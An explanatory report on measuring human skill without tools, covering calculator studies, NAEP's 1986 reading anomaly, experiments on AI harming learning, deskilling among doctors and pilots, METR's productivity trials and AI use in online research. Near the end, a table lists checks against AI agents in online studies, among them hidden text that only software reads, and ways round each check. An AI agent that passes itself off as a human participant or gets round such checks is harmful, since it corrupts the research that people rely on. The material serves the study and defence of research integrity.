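Examiners can sometimes correct individual questions instead of the total score. The makers of the GRE had tried out many questions without calculators before they decided to supply one. Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008), in *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, concluded that most of these questions needed no adjustment. For those likely to be sensitive to calculators, raising the expected percentage of right answers by about four points was enough. This works when few questions on a test depend on arithmetic, but it would not have worked for NAEP's multiplication questions.

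Linking scores in this way also removes the benefit candidates might hope to get from the tool. The US military bans calculators from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which it uses to decide who can enlist. The Office of People Analytics advised keeping the ban. To lift it, the military would have to review every existing question, try questions out with calculators, test a new representative sample of the population, set new time limits and link the new scores to the old scale. The link would then cancel any average gain, so an applicant who fails without a calculator might still fail with one.

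In 2023 the Pentagon was nevertheless considering allowing calculators, while some would-be recruits were scoring too low to enlist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military is ‘carefully considering’ allowing use of calculators on entrance exam*. If it hoped to enlist more people this way, the office's objection was sound, because if the new scores were correctly linked to the old ones, calculators would bring in more recruits only if the military also accepted a lower standard.

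But the office goes too far when it says that the link would make scores with and without calculators interchangeable. The two pupils in the physics example had equal scores without calculators but very different scores with them, and subtracting the same amount from both calculator scores does not make them equal. Calculators could change who qualifies for the military even if the same number of people qualified.

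### NAEP's reading results in 1986

A trend in scores can break even when test-takers get no new help. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP reading scores fell steeply between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found this impossible to believe. Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor the publishers of other tests had seen a similar fall in reading.

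NAEP delayed the results and looked for an explanation. One theory was that the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a testing day had upset children, but this did not yield an explanation. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the many small changes NAEP had made to the assessment since 1984, or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had.

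*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes the findings of a panel of 15 experts appointed by the Education Department. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weak readers most. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high because stricter graduation rules had led more students to drop out, which raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

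One panel member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the fall was real and that schools had harmed weak readers by moving away from phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large drop in two years. Weak readers' scores had fallen most, which fitted both explanations, so further study of the 1986 scores was unlikely to settle the argument.

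In 1988 NAEP ran a bridge study, two years late, in which it gave samples of pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 tests. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The rest of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. So Chall may have been right that reading had declined, but not that it had declined as much as the scores suggested. NAEP still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of its report on trends.

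In a later history of the assessment for the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium*, Haertel explains that NAEP had moved questions within the test booklets and put different questions around them. These changes did not give pupils any information or do any reading for them. Allowing a calculator or an AI model changes a test far more, so an examiner has even less reason to assume that old and new scores are comparable.

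In the 1990 report, Albert Beaton drew a lesson that testing specialists still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." He added that nobody can follow this rule exactly. NAEP had been rearranging and reformatting its questions since it began to measure trends.

### Running two series side by side

NAEP was already following Beaton's rule in part. When it redesigned its tests in 1984, two years before the strange reading results, it kept a smaller assessment that used the old procedures. The new assessment became "main NAEP" and the old one "long-term trend NAEP". Campbell (1996), in *Report in Brief*, explains that NAEP needs the old series to follow achievement over time and the new one to test what schools now teach, and that their results are not directly comparable.

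Main NAEP changed a great deal in the early 1990s. It introduced longer written answers, and by the time of Loveless's paper it allowed calculators on 35% to 40% of its questions for fourth graders, who are about nine. The long-term series still based its results on work without calculators. The matched items that pupils answered with calculators were an experiment and did not count towards the national score.

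Young children's gains in mathematics looked much larger on main NAEP than on the long-term series. ASCD's *The Arithmetic Gap* (2004), an article in an education magazine, reports that fourth graders gained 0.69 standard deviations on main NAEP between 1990 and 2003, while nine-year-olds gained only 0.06 on the long-term series between 1990 and 1999. Some of the difference comes from the four extra years. Brookings' *Trends in Math Achievement* reports a smaller main NAEP gain of 0.29 standard deviations. That is about a year's worth of mathematics, compared with about a month's worth on the long-term series.

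Calculators cannot explain all of this, because main NAEP also had more geometry, data analysis and problem solving. Haertel also cites a 2010 comparison that found almost no statistically significant differences between the two series' trends, although it had little power to detect them. The two series show that pupils may improve at one kind of mathematics and not at another, but measuring how much of a difference comes from the calculator requires matched items.

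A skill that schools no longer emphasise is still worth measuring. Haertel quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who argued in 1963 that if a new mathematics course drops most computation, it is still reasonable to ask how well its students compute. The answer would either reassure doubters or show everyone what the new course had given up. The same argument applies to unaided writing or programming in a course that allows AI.

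A parallel series is expensive, however. About 31,000 pupils took the long-term tests in 1994, in addition to those who took main NAEP. The board postponed the 2016 round, first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly to save money. Longer gaps between rounds make it harder to tell when a skill began to fall.

Even the old series needs occasional changes, and each change needs its own bridge study. The samples that take the old version are usually small, so each bridge adds some random error, and the errors build up over the years. In 2004 NAEP updated the long-term tests and gave both versions. The average reading score of nine-year-olds was 3 points lower on the new version. But the difference was 7 points at the 10th percentile and only 1 point at the 90th, so a single correction would have been wrong for both weak and strong readers.

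A change in permitted help was partly responsible for the fall in the average NAEP reading score. The new rules allowed pupils with disabilities more help, so NAEP could include pupils it had previously left out. Most of them had low scores, which lowered the average even though no pupil had become a worse reader. Examiners who compare scores before and after a change of rules need to check whether the same kinds of people are still taking the test.

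The questions in a long-running test series can also stop measuring what they used to measure. NAEP's original mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and its reading objectives included using a library's card catalogue. Few pupils today have ever used either, so a low score on such a question would be almost no evidence of how well they do mathematics or read. By 2004 the science questions were so out of date that the board suspended the long-term science test. Haertel thinks NAEP's efforts to keep the tests unchanged through the 1990s may have made them worse at measuring change.

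A falling score can mean that pupils have lost a skill or that the question is out of date. If pupils do worse at multiplying on paper because they have stopped practising it, the series is recording the loss it was meant to detect. The score stops being informative when pupils still have the skill but fail because they do not understand the question's wording, setting or format. Examiners can check this by rewriting an old question in familiar terms and giving both versions to comparable groups without the tool. If pupils do much better on the new version, the old question is measuring something besides the skill. Since 2004 NAEP has been able to replace dated questions in the long-term series with new ones written to the same objectives.

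## What regular help does to unaided skill

People who have worked with a tool for months may do worse without it than people who never had it. Some tool users may never have learned the skill, because the tool did the part of the work that would have taught them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes this problem among junior programmers. Others may have had the skill and lost it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Others may still have the skill but put in less effort or attention during the test. Someone used to a tool that catches mistakes may look less carefully even when it is switched off.

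A single unaided score is not enough to tell these apart. In an invented example, a factory tests three inspectors who have spent a year using AI to find faulty parts. Each now scores 50% without it.

| Inspector | Unaided score a year ago | Unaided score today | Unaided score today with a large bonus for accuracy | Similar inspectors who never had the tool | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
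| New recruit | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% | Failure to learn |
| Experienced | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | Deskilling |
| Experienced | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% | Reduced effort |

To tell the three apart, the factory needs an earlier score, a comparison group and a test on which people have a strong reason to do well. It should assign the tool at random, because eager users may differ from people who avoid it. It should also offer the bonus before anyone has practised without the tool. Otherwise, a rusty inspector may recover after a few days' practice, and the factory could mistake deskilling for lack of effort.

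A student who lets AI do her exercises makes less effort and learns less, and a bonus on exam day can't make up for what she didn't learn.

### Calculators and arithmetic on paper

Calculators have the longest record of experiments. In a typical study, researchers compared the final test results of classes that used calculators in mathematics lessons with those of classes that did not. Hembree (1984) combined 79 research reports in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*. He found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. He and Donald Dessart published a well-known article on this research in 1986.

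Aimee Ellington reached a similarly favourable result in 2003 from 54 studies. *The Impact of Graphing Calculator Use* (Sherron, Dimock and Foshay, 2007) reports that she found improvements in both operational and paper-and-pencil skills when classes used calculators in lessons and in tests.

The benefit of using calculators in lessons depends heavily on whether the final test allows them. Loveless (2004) grouped the studies of computation on that basis. In 13 studies that allowed calculators in the final test, pupils who had used them in lessons scored an average of 0.43 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 67th. In 15 studies that did not allow them, the average difference was 0.03, which was not statistically significant. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, had already reported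 benefits for computation, especially when the final test allowed calculators.

The 0.43 average therefore measures assisted performance, including any improvement in using the calculator. The 0.03 average measures unaided skill, and suggests that regular calculator use neither helped nor harmed it much. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them may also reflect other differences, such as the pupils' ages or the length of the experiment.

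The result for unaided skill is good evidence against the prediction that older pupils would forget their arithmetic as soon as schools allowed calculators. It does not show what happens when calculators replace practice, as they would in a school that stopped teaching long division. Pupils in these experiments followed the same curriculum as the comparison classes, and Hembree's finding is about calculators used "in concert with" traditional teaching.

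An average near zero can also hide harm to one group and gains in another. Hembree's result for fourth graders is a reason to suspect this, and there was little research on young children. Fewer than a fifth of Ellington's studies included pupils in fourth grade or below, when schools teach basic arithmetic. She advised using calculators in those grades only for experimentation and developing concepts. The Scottish mathematics committee had wanted much the same in 1977, and there is no good reason in these reviews to reject that advice.

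A study by Sherron and colleagues shows that a tool can hide a lack of progress. They gave 309 algebra students in Texas and Arkansas a 40-question test at the start of the school year and two more versions later. The students averaged 12.4 on the first test and 11.9 on one later version, both without graphing calculators, and 15.7 on the other later version, which they took with calculators. The researchers correctly concluded that students performed better with a calculator. But anyone who compared only the first score with the calculator score would have reported a gain of 3.3 points, even though unaided scores had not risen.

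The study can't show that calculators caused this, because it had no comparison group that learned algebra without them. The tests also didn't count towards anything, so students may not have tried very hard. One of the three authors worked for Texas Instruments.

### When AI supplies the answers

With AI, a learner can hand over much more than the arithmetic. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely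 resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the help students had during the practice period. The groups were comparable because the school had placed students in classes at random. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

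During practice, students with textbooks earned 28% of the marks. GPT Base raised this by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36. In the exam, the textbook group earned 32%, and students who had practised with GPT Base earned about 5 points less. Newspapers and later papers quote this difference as a 17% fall, and it amounts to about 0.2 standard deviations. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so GPT Tutor produced no detectable gain in unaided skill even though it more than doubled practice scores.

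GPT Base also often got the math wrong. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, it was right only 51% of the time. Logical errors, its most common kind, badly hurt students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions, where students should have lost the most if the errors had misled them. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the tool as a crutch. If so, a current model that gets every practice problem right would not remove the harm, and might increase it by giving students less reason to check its answers.

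Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school therefore can't rely on asking students whether AI is helping them learn.

Most other explanations for the lower exam scores are unlikely. Students in both AI groups had laptops, so laptops alone do not explain why only one group did worse. The exam counted towards students' final grades, which gave all of them a reason to try. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts, since each exam came at the end of the session.

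In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger effect among 52 professional and freelance developers. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

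The group that had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and Shen and Tamkin's recordings suggest why. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median developer with AI ran into one. Errors that forced developers to understand how Trio works were much rarer in the AI group.

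The developers with AI learned less and were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 without AI did not. The experimenters had told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of $150, and nobody needed Trio for their job. A developer who expected to use the library for the next year might have studied the AI's code more carefully. But a junior employee with a deadline may be in much the same position as these participants.

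Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents to leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does, because people using an agent don't have to work out what to ask. Their experiment did not test this.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a later experiment with 55 programming students, found an effect in the same direction. The 26 students who worked without AI scored higher on a quiz, both immediately and at a later date. At the later date, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. The quiz is the more useful result, because students may be able to write code without remembering a particular line. The students without AI also worked for longer, about 24 minutes compared with 16, which may explain some of their advantage. The AI group might have caught up if they had spent the eight minutes they saved on more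 practice.

### Which uses of AI preserved learning

Some people who used AI in these experiments learned as much as people who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
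| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| *No AI* | 26 | 23 min | 67% |

The developers who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took about as long. Those who did worst asked AI for help many times but never tried to understand the errors it fixed. The 86% comes from two people and could easily be luck. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no clear difference.

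The table is also hard to interpret because the developers chose how to use AI. Someone who wants to understand the code, or who already knows related libraries, may ask better questions and would probably also score well without AI. So the table does not show that a developer who hands everything to AI would have scored 65% if told to ask about concepts instead.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that measured what people could do after losing access to AI. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access. In trials with 1,222 participants,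 Liu and colleagues found that AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

In another study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no difference to their improvement after controlling for effort and initial ability. This fits the results for the developers in the table, where the kind of question they asked seems to have mattered more than the number.

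Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same difference over a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Heavier reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to substitute it for practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Because Codeforces does not stop anyone using AI, ratings earned there may include AI's help, so Yao also checked who had reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds letting through users who had combined AI with practice and excluding those who had replaced practice with it.

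Fan points out that none of the experiments assigned people at random to do more or less of the thinking. Some researchers did assign different versions of the tool, such as Bastani and colleagues' GPT Base and GPT Tutor. That comparison suggests that hints are safer than answers, though GPT Tutor also made fewer mistakes. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI judged their attempts and gave advice. Learners improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The AI could not replace practice, because learners had to produce every reply before it commented.

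However, more effort from the learner is not always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues gave some students direct AI feedback and others only prompts to reflect on their work. Students who received direct feedback had about three times higher odds of revising their work, and novices often did not know what to do with the prompts. Revision does not measure unaided skill, but a beginner who cannot act on a prompt is unlikely to learn from it.

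### Tutoring over weeks and months

Short experiments cannot show how AI affects a year of schooling. Three larger and longer trials of AI tutors appeared in 2026, with mixed results.

The most favourable result came from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a study of 48 secondary school mathematics classes with 1,763 students. In half of the classes, teachers used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the other classes. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The conversion makes the effect sound more dramatic because it implies that students in those countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations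 a year.

The scores came from externally validated assessments, not from work that students did with Gemini. If students took these assessments without Gemini, as is normal for a school test, the trial shows that regular AI help can raise unaided skill. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the design in advance, and the AEA RCT Registry records that 1,637 students, about 93% of those enrolled, were still in the study at the end. The trial compared lessons built around the tutor with ordinary lessons and did not test the effect of using a general chatbot for homework.

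*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools made small gains using Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor, similar to the gains of pupils who used the lessons without it. Pupils who had the tutor seldom used it, so the trial is better evidence about whether children will use an AI tutor than about how it affects their skills.

The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Final grades often combine exams with coursework that students could do with AI, so they are an imperfect measure of unaided skill, and the drop does not show whether these students failed to learn.

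Two other studies in Fan's review tested skill without AI after a longer period. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a teaching platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered then fell, while their scores on unsupervised work rose. The researchers did not assign ChatGPT use at random, so other changes over the same years may have contributed, but it would be hard to explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions without pointing to AI or some other form of unsupervised help.

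The evidence is therefore strong that novices fail to learn when AI supplies answers they would otherwise have worked out. That conclusion does not extend to all regular use. Contractor and Reyes measured a gain in performance without AI, and the Sierra Leone trial probably did too. No experiment has yet followed learners long enough to show whether training with AI for several years makes someone a weaker professional. The closest so far is Riva and colleagues' study of patent lawyers, who worked with AI for three months.

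### Doctors who had already learned

To test for deskilling, researchers need different evidence, from people who could do the work before the tool arrived. The most cited study is on colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools analyze the video and mark suspicious spots.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at several centres before and after those centres introduced an AI tool. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

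This is the right measure, because it records what experienced doctors do without the tool. But nobody assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of objections from the doctors and researchers who replied to the study.

The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Age, for example, generally affects this number. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients dropped from 67% to 37%, the overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill. A change that large in one characteristic would be easy to notice, but smaller changes in several could add up to a similar drop.

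Only 19 doctors took part, so a few who got worse for unrelated reasons could have moved the average. Doctors elsewhere may also respond differently to AI.

Doctors do most of their looking while drawing the camera back out, but the study did not report how long they spent doing this, known as the withdrawal time. If they had started to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they were just as able to recognise one. The published figures therefore do not show whether the cause was deskilling or reduced effort.

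Critics also noted that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Margondai and colleagues find this difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It weakens the case for such a loss, but less than they suggest. Advanced growths are fewer and usually larger, so a doctor who has become worse at noticing small, flat adenomas might still find nearly all the advanced growths. And with 19 doctors, a real fall could still fail to reach statistical significance.

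An earlier randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found that AI tools of this kind did not improve detection. Doctors could still come to depend on such a tool if having it on made them search less carefully. If the AI finds some adenomas that doctors would have missed, but they miss others because they are searching less carefully, the total found with AI could stay the same while their unaided performance declines. The trial is consistent with this account but does nothing to confirm it.

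The study gives reason for concern but does not prove deskilling. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still counted it as the only field evidence of its kind. In September Gan and Gan called it the closest observation available but accepted that it could not separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. A better study would show the same recorded procedures, with known adenomas, to doctors before and after a period of AI use, and to similar doctors who had not used it. All the doctors would then see the same patients and have the same time to look.

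### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than doctors have, and they still have to be able to fly by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation removes the practice operators need for emergencies. Later simulator studies of pilots support part of her warning.

Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. According to Margondai and colleagues, the weaker skills included keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A pilot might hold the right height and speed but be slow to work out which instrument had failed.

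Pilots need practice to maintain their manual flying skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots manually fly a precision approach, which follows a narrow path down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since they had left flight school. A captain with thousands of hours, most of them on autopilot, may therefore fly the approach worse than a junior colleague who flies by hand every week.

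Haslbeck and Hoermann chose pilots at random, which makes the sample more representative of airline pilots, but they did not randomly assign recent practice. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may practise more and also be better at it. Pilots on short routes land more often than those on long ones, and may differ from them in other ways. These studies show that pilots with more recent practice tend to be more skilled, but only an experiment that varied the practice could show how much skill it preserves.

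Research on other skills makes a causal link more likely. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that skills decay when people stop using them, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. Casner's finding fits this pattern well. The faster decay of cognitive skills is also a concern for people who use AI, since the work AI takes over is mostly thinking.

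Some evidence from outside aviation comes from satellite navigation. In a study that Margondai and colleagues cite, people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over the next three years. People with a poor sense of direction probably use GPS more, which could explain their worse memory but less easily the steeper decline. As counterevidence, Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 adults over about 50, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which could also produce this result. The meta-analysis also concerns general cognitive health, and someone without cognitive impairment may still be unable to find their way across town without a phone.

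There is fairly good evidence that people lose a skill when they stop practising it, whatever the reason. The evidence that AI has already made experts worse at their jobs is much weaker and comes mainly from the colonoscopy study.

### Lost skill or less effort

Reduced effort on the day is the least directly studied of the three. Gan and Gan distinguish between reviewers who have lost competence, those who defer to a tool, and those who have not followed what is going on, though all of them may miss the same error. Casner's pilots let their minds wander more when using automation, which shows that a tool can reduce attention while it is in use, but not whether people remain less attentive once it is off.

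Low effort in the final test does not convincingly explain the results of the learning experiments. Bastani's students were working for marks. Shen and Tamkin's developers had little at stake, but both groups received the same pay and found the quiz about equally difficult. Some of those who had used AI said afterwards that they had been "lazy" during the programming tasks and wished they had paid more attention to the library. That was before the quiz, when they were supposed to be learning, so it counts as a failure to learn rather than low effort in the test.

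Practising experts may do worse without help because they are making less effort, rather than because they have lost skill. An experienced doctor who has found hundreds of adenomas is unlikely to forget within months what one looks like, but could easily fall into the habit of searching more quickly. None of these studies paid experts more for accuracy or checked whether their scores recovered as soon as they had a reason to concentrate, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

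This difference affects what a hospital should do when its detection rate falls. If its records show that doctors now draw the camera out in six minutes instead of nine, it should first ask them to slow down and see whether the rate recovers. If they take as long as before, examine similar patients and still find fewer adenomas, they probably need practice without the AI.

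## Why people working without AI are becoming hard to study

An unaided baseline is the measured performance of people working without AI. A hospital needs one to find out whether its doctors have lost skill, a firm needs one to calculate how much time AI saves, and a company needs one to support a claim that its model is better than human experts.

Baselines for how well people work without AI are getting harder to collect. Many people no longer want to work without AI, even for pay, and some who agree to use it anyway. Researchers also have to decide what counts as working without AI when search engines and other ordinary software have it built in.

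### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, discovered the problem when it tried to repeat one of its experiments. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The developers chose the tasks, and METR then randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers thought it was speeding them up.

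METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results but warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
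| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some people online reported the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, a mistake that Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR's developer productivity research*. Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either result. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter also does not compare the same group of people before and after, because six of the original 16 did not return.

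METR was more worried that some developers and tasks had dropped out of the data. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

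In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. But the developer dreads doing the last three by hand and never submits them to the trial. The trial can then compare only 70 hours with 63, so its estimated saving is 10%. Random assignment does not correct this underestimate, because it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

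METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saves, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon tasks that are going badly, the remaining unaided times are too short. Some developers also started an AI agent and did other work while it ran, which made it hard to tell how long the task had taken them.

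None of this shows that AI saved developers a lot of time. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. It also believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible because the tools had improved, but the participants' impressions add little evidence, since developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

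Lower pay may explain some of the refusals. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the follow-up. It thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that lower pay probably contributed. A developer might have put up with 20 hours of slow work for $150 an hour but not for $50. The trial cannot separate the two causes, because the pay and the tools changed together. METR could have separated them by offering the old rate to some developers chosen at random.

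Refusals to work without AI could distort a study of human skill even more than METR's study of how AI affects speed, because the people who refuse may be those who have lost the most skill. Suppose ten developers each scored 70 on an unaided test in 2024, and three of them have since come to depend on AI and would now score 40. The true average has fallen to 61. If those three decline to retake the test, researchers get an average of 70 and conclude that nothing has changed. METR's data do not show whether the developers who refused were worse without AI, and some may have had better uses for their time.

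### Hidden AI use in online studies

Researchers who run studies online can easily find participants but cannot see how they produce their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM pollution" to mean the ways large language models, the technology behind chatbots, distort such studies. Some participants use a chatbot for part of the work, such as translating the instructions. Others hand the whole study to an AI agent, which reads the pages and fills in the answers. Even people who use no AI may behave differently because they suspect that others do. They may add typing errors to look human, or try less hard because they assume everyone is cheating.

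In a pilot study, 45% of participants recruited through the website Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of them may not have used AI, since people also paste answers they drafted in a word processor. But some answers were obviously AI-generated. In one of the same research group's studies, a participant answered, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

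Rilla and colleagues added several checks to the main study, which had about 1,000 participants.

| Check | Participants it caught | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Box to tick, sometimes followed by a short test, to confirm that the participant is human | 0.2% | Take over from the agent for the test |
| Software that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks | 2.7% | Type out a chatbot's answers by hand |
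| Text that people cannot see but software can read | 1.6% | Use an agent that recognises the trap |
| Block on copying and pasting | 4.7% tried | Give a chatbot a screenshot |

Only two of the 16 people caught by the invisible text also had suspicious behaviour scores, so either check alone would have missed most of the people the other caught. A few participants who had passed the checks gave identical nonsensical answers. Copying and pasting fell from 45% to 4.7%, which is encouraging but does not show how much AI use remained. The checks may have deterred people from using AI, or just from using it in a way the researchers could see.

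In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) looked at how well a participant could do by cheating with AI. They sent 23 AI models screenshots of eight dull tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. The models averaged 100% on addition and at least 90% on three other tasks, but only 37% at copying a string of symbols, 27% at counting zeros and 25% on small sudokus. Every model cost a small fraction of what a person would earn for the same work at the usual rates of pay in online experiments.

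These averages make the hard tasks look safer than they are, because a participant needs only one good model. The best models for counting zeros and for sudoku each got 85% right. Belotti and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if the model took more than two minutes or exceeded a length limit, which would not necessarily stop a real participant. Better models have come out since. The experiment shows that cheating would take little effort and often succeed, but it does not show how many participants cheat.

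A researcher could switch to tasks that AI still does badly, but this might change what the study measures, as it did with Hume's puzzles. Counting zeros depends on patient visual search, while addition depends on arithmetic.

### What "without AI" means

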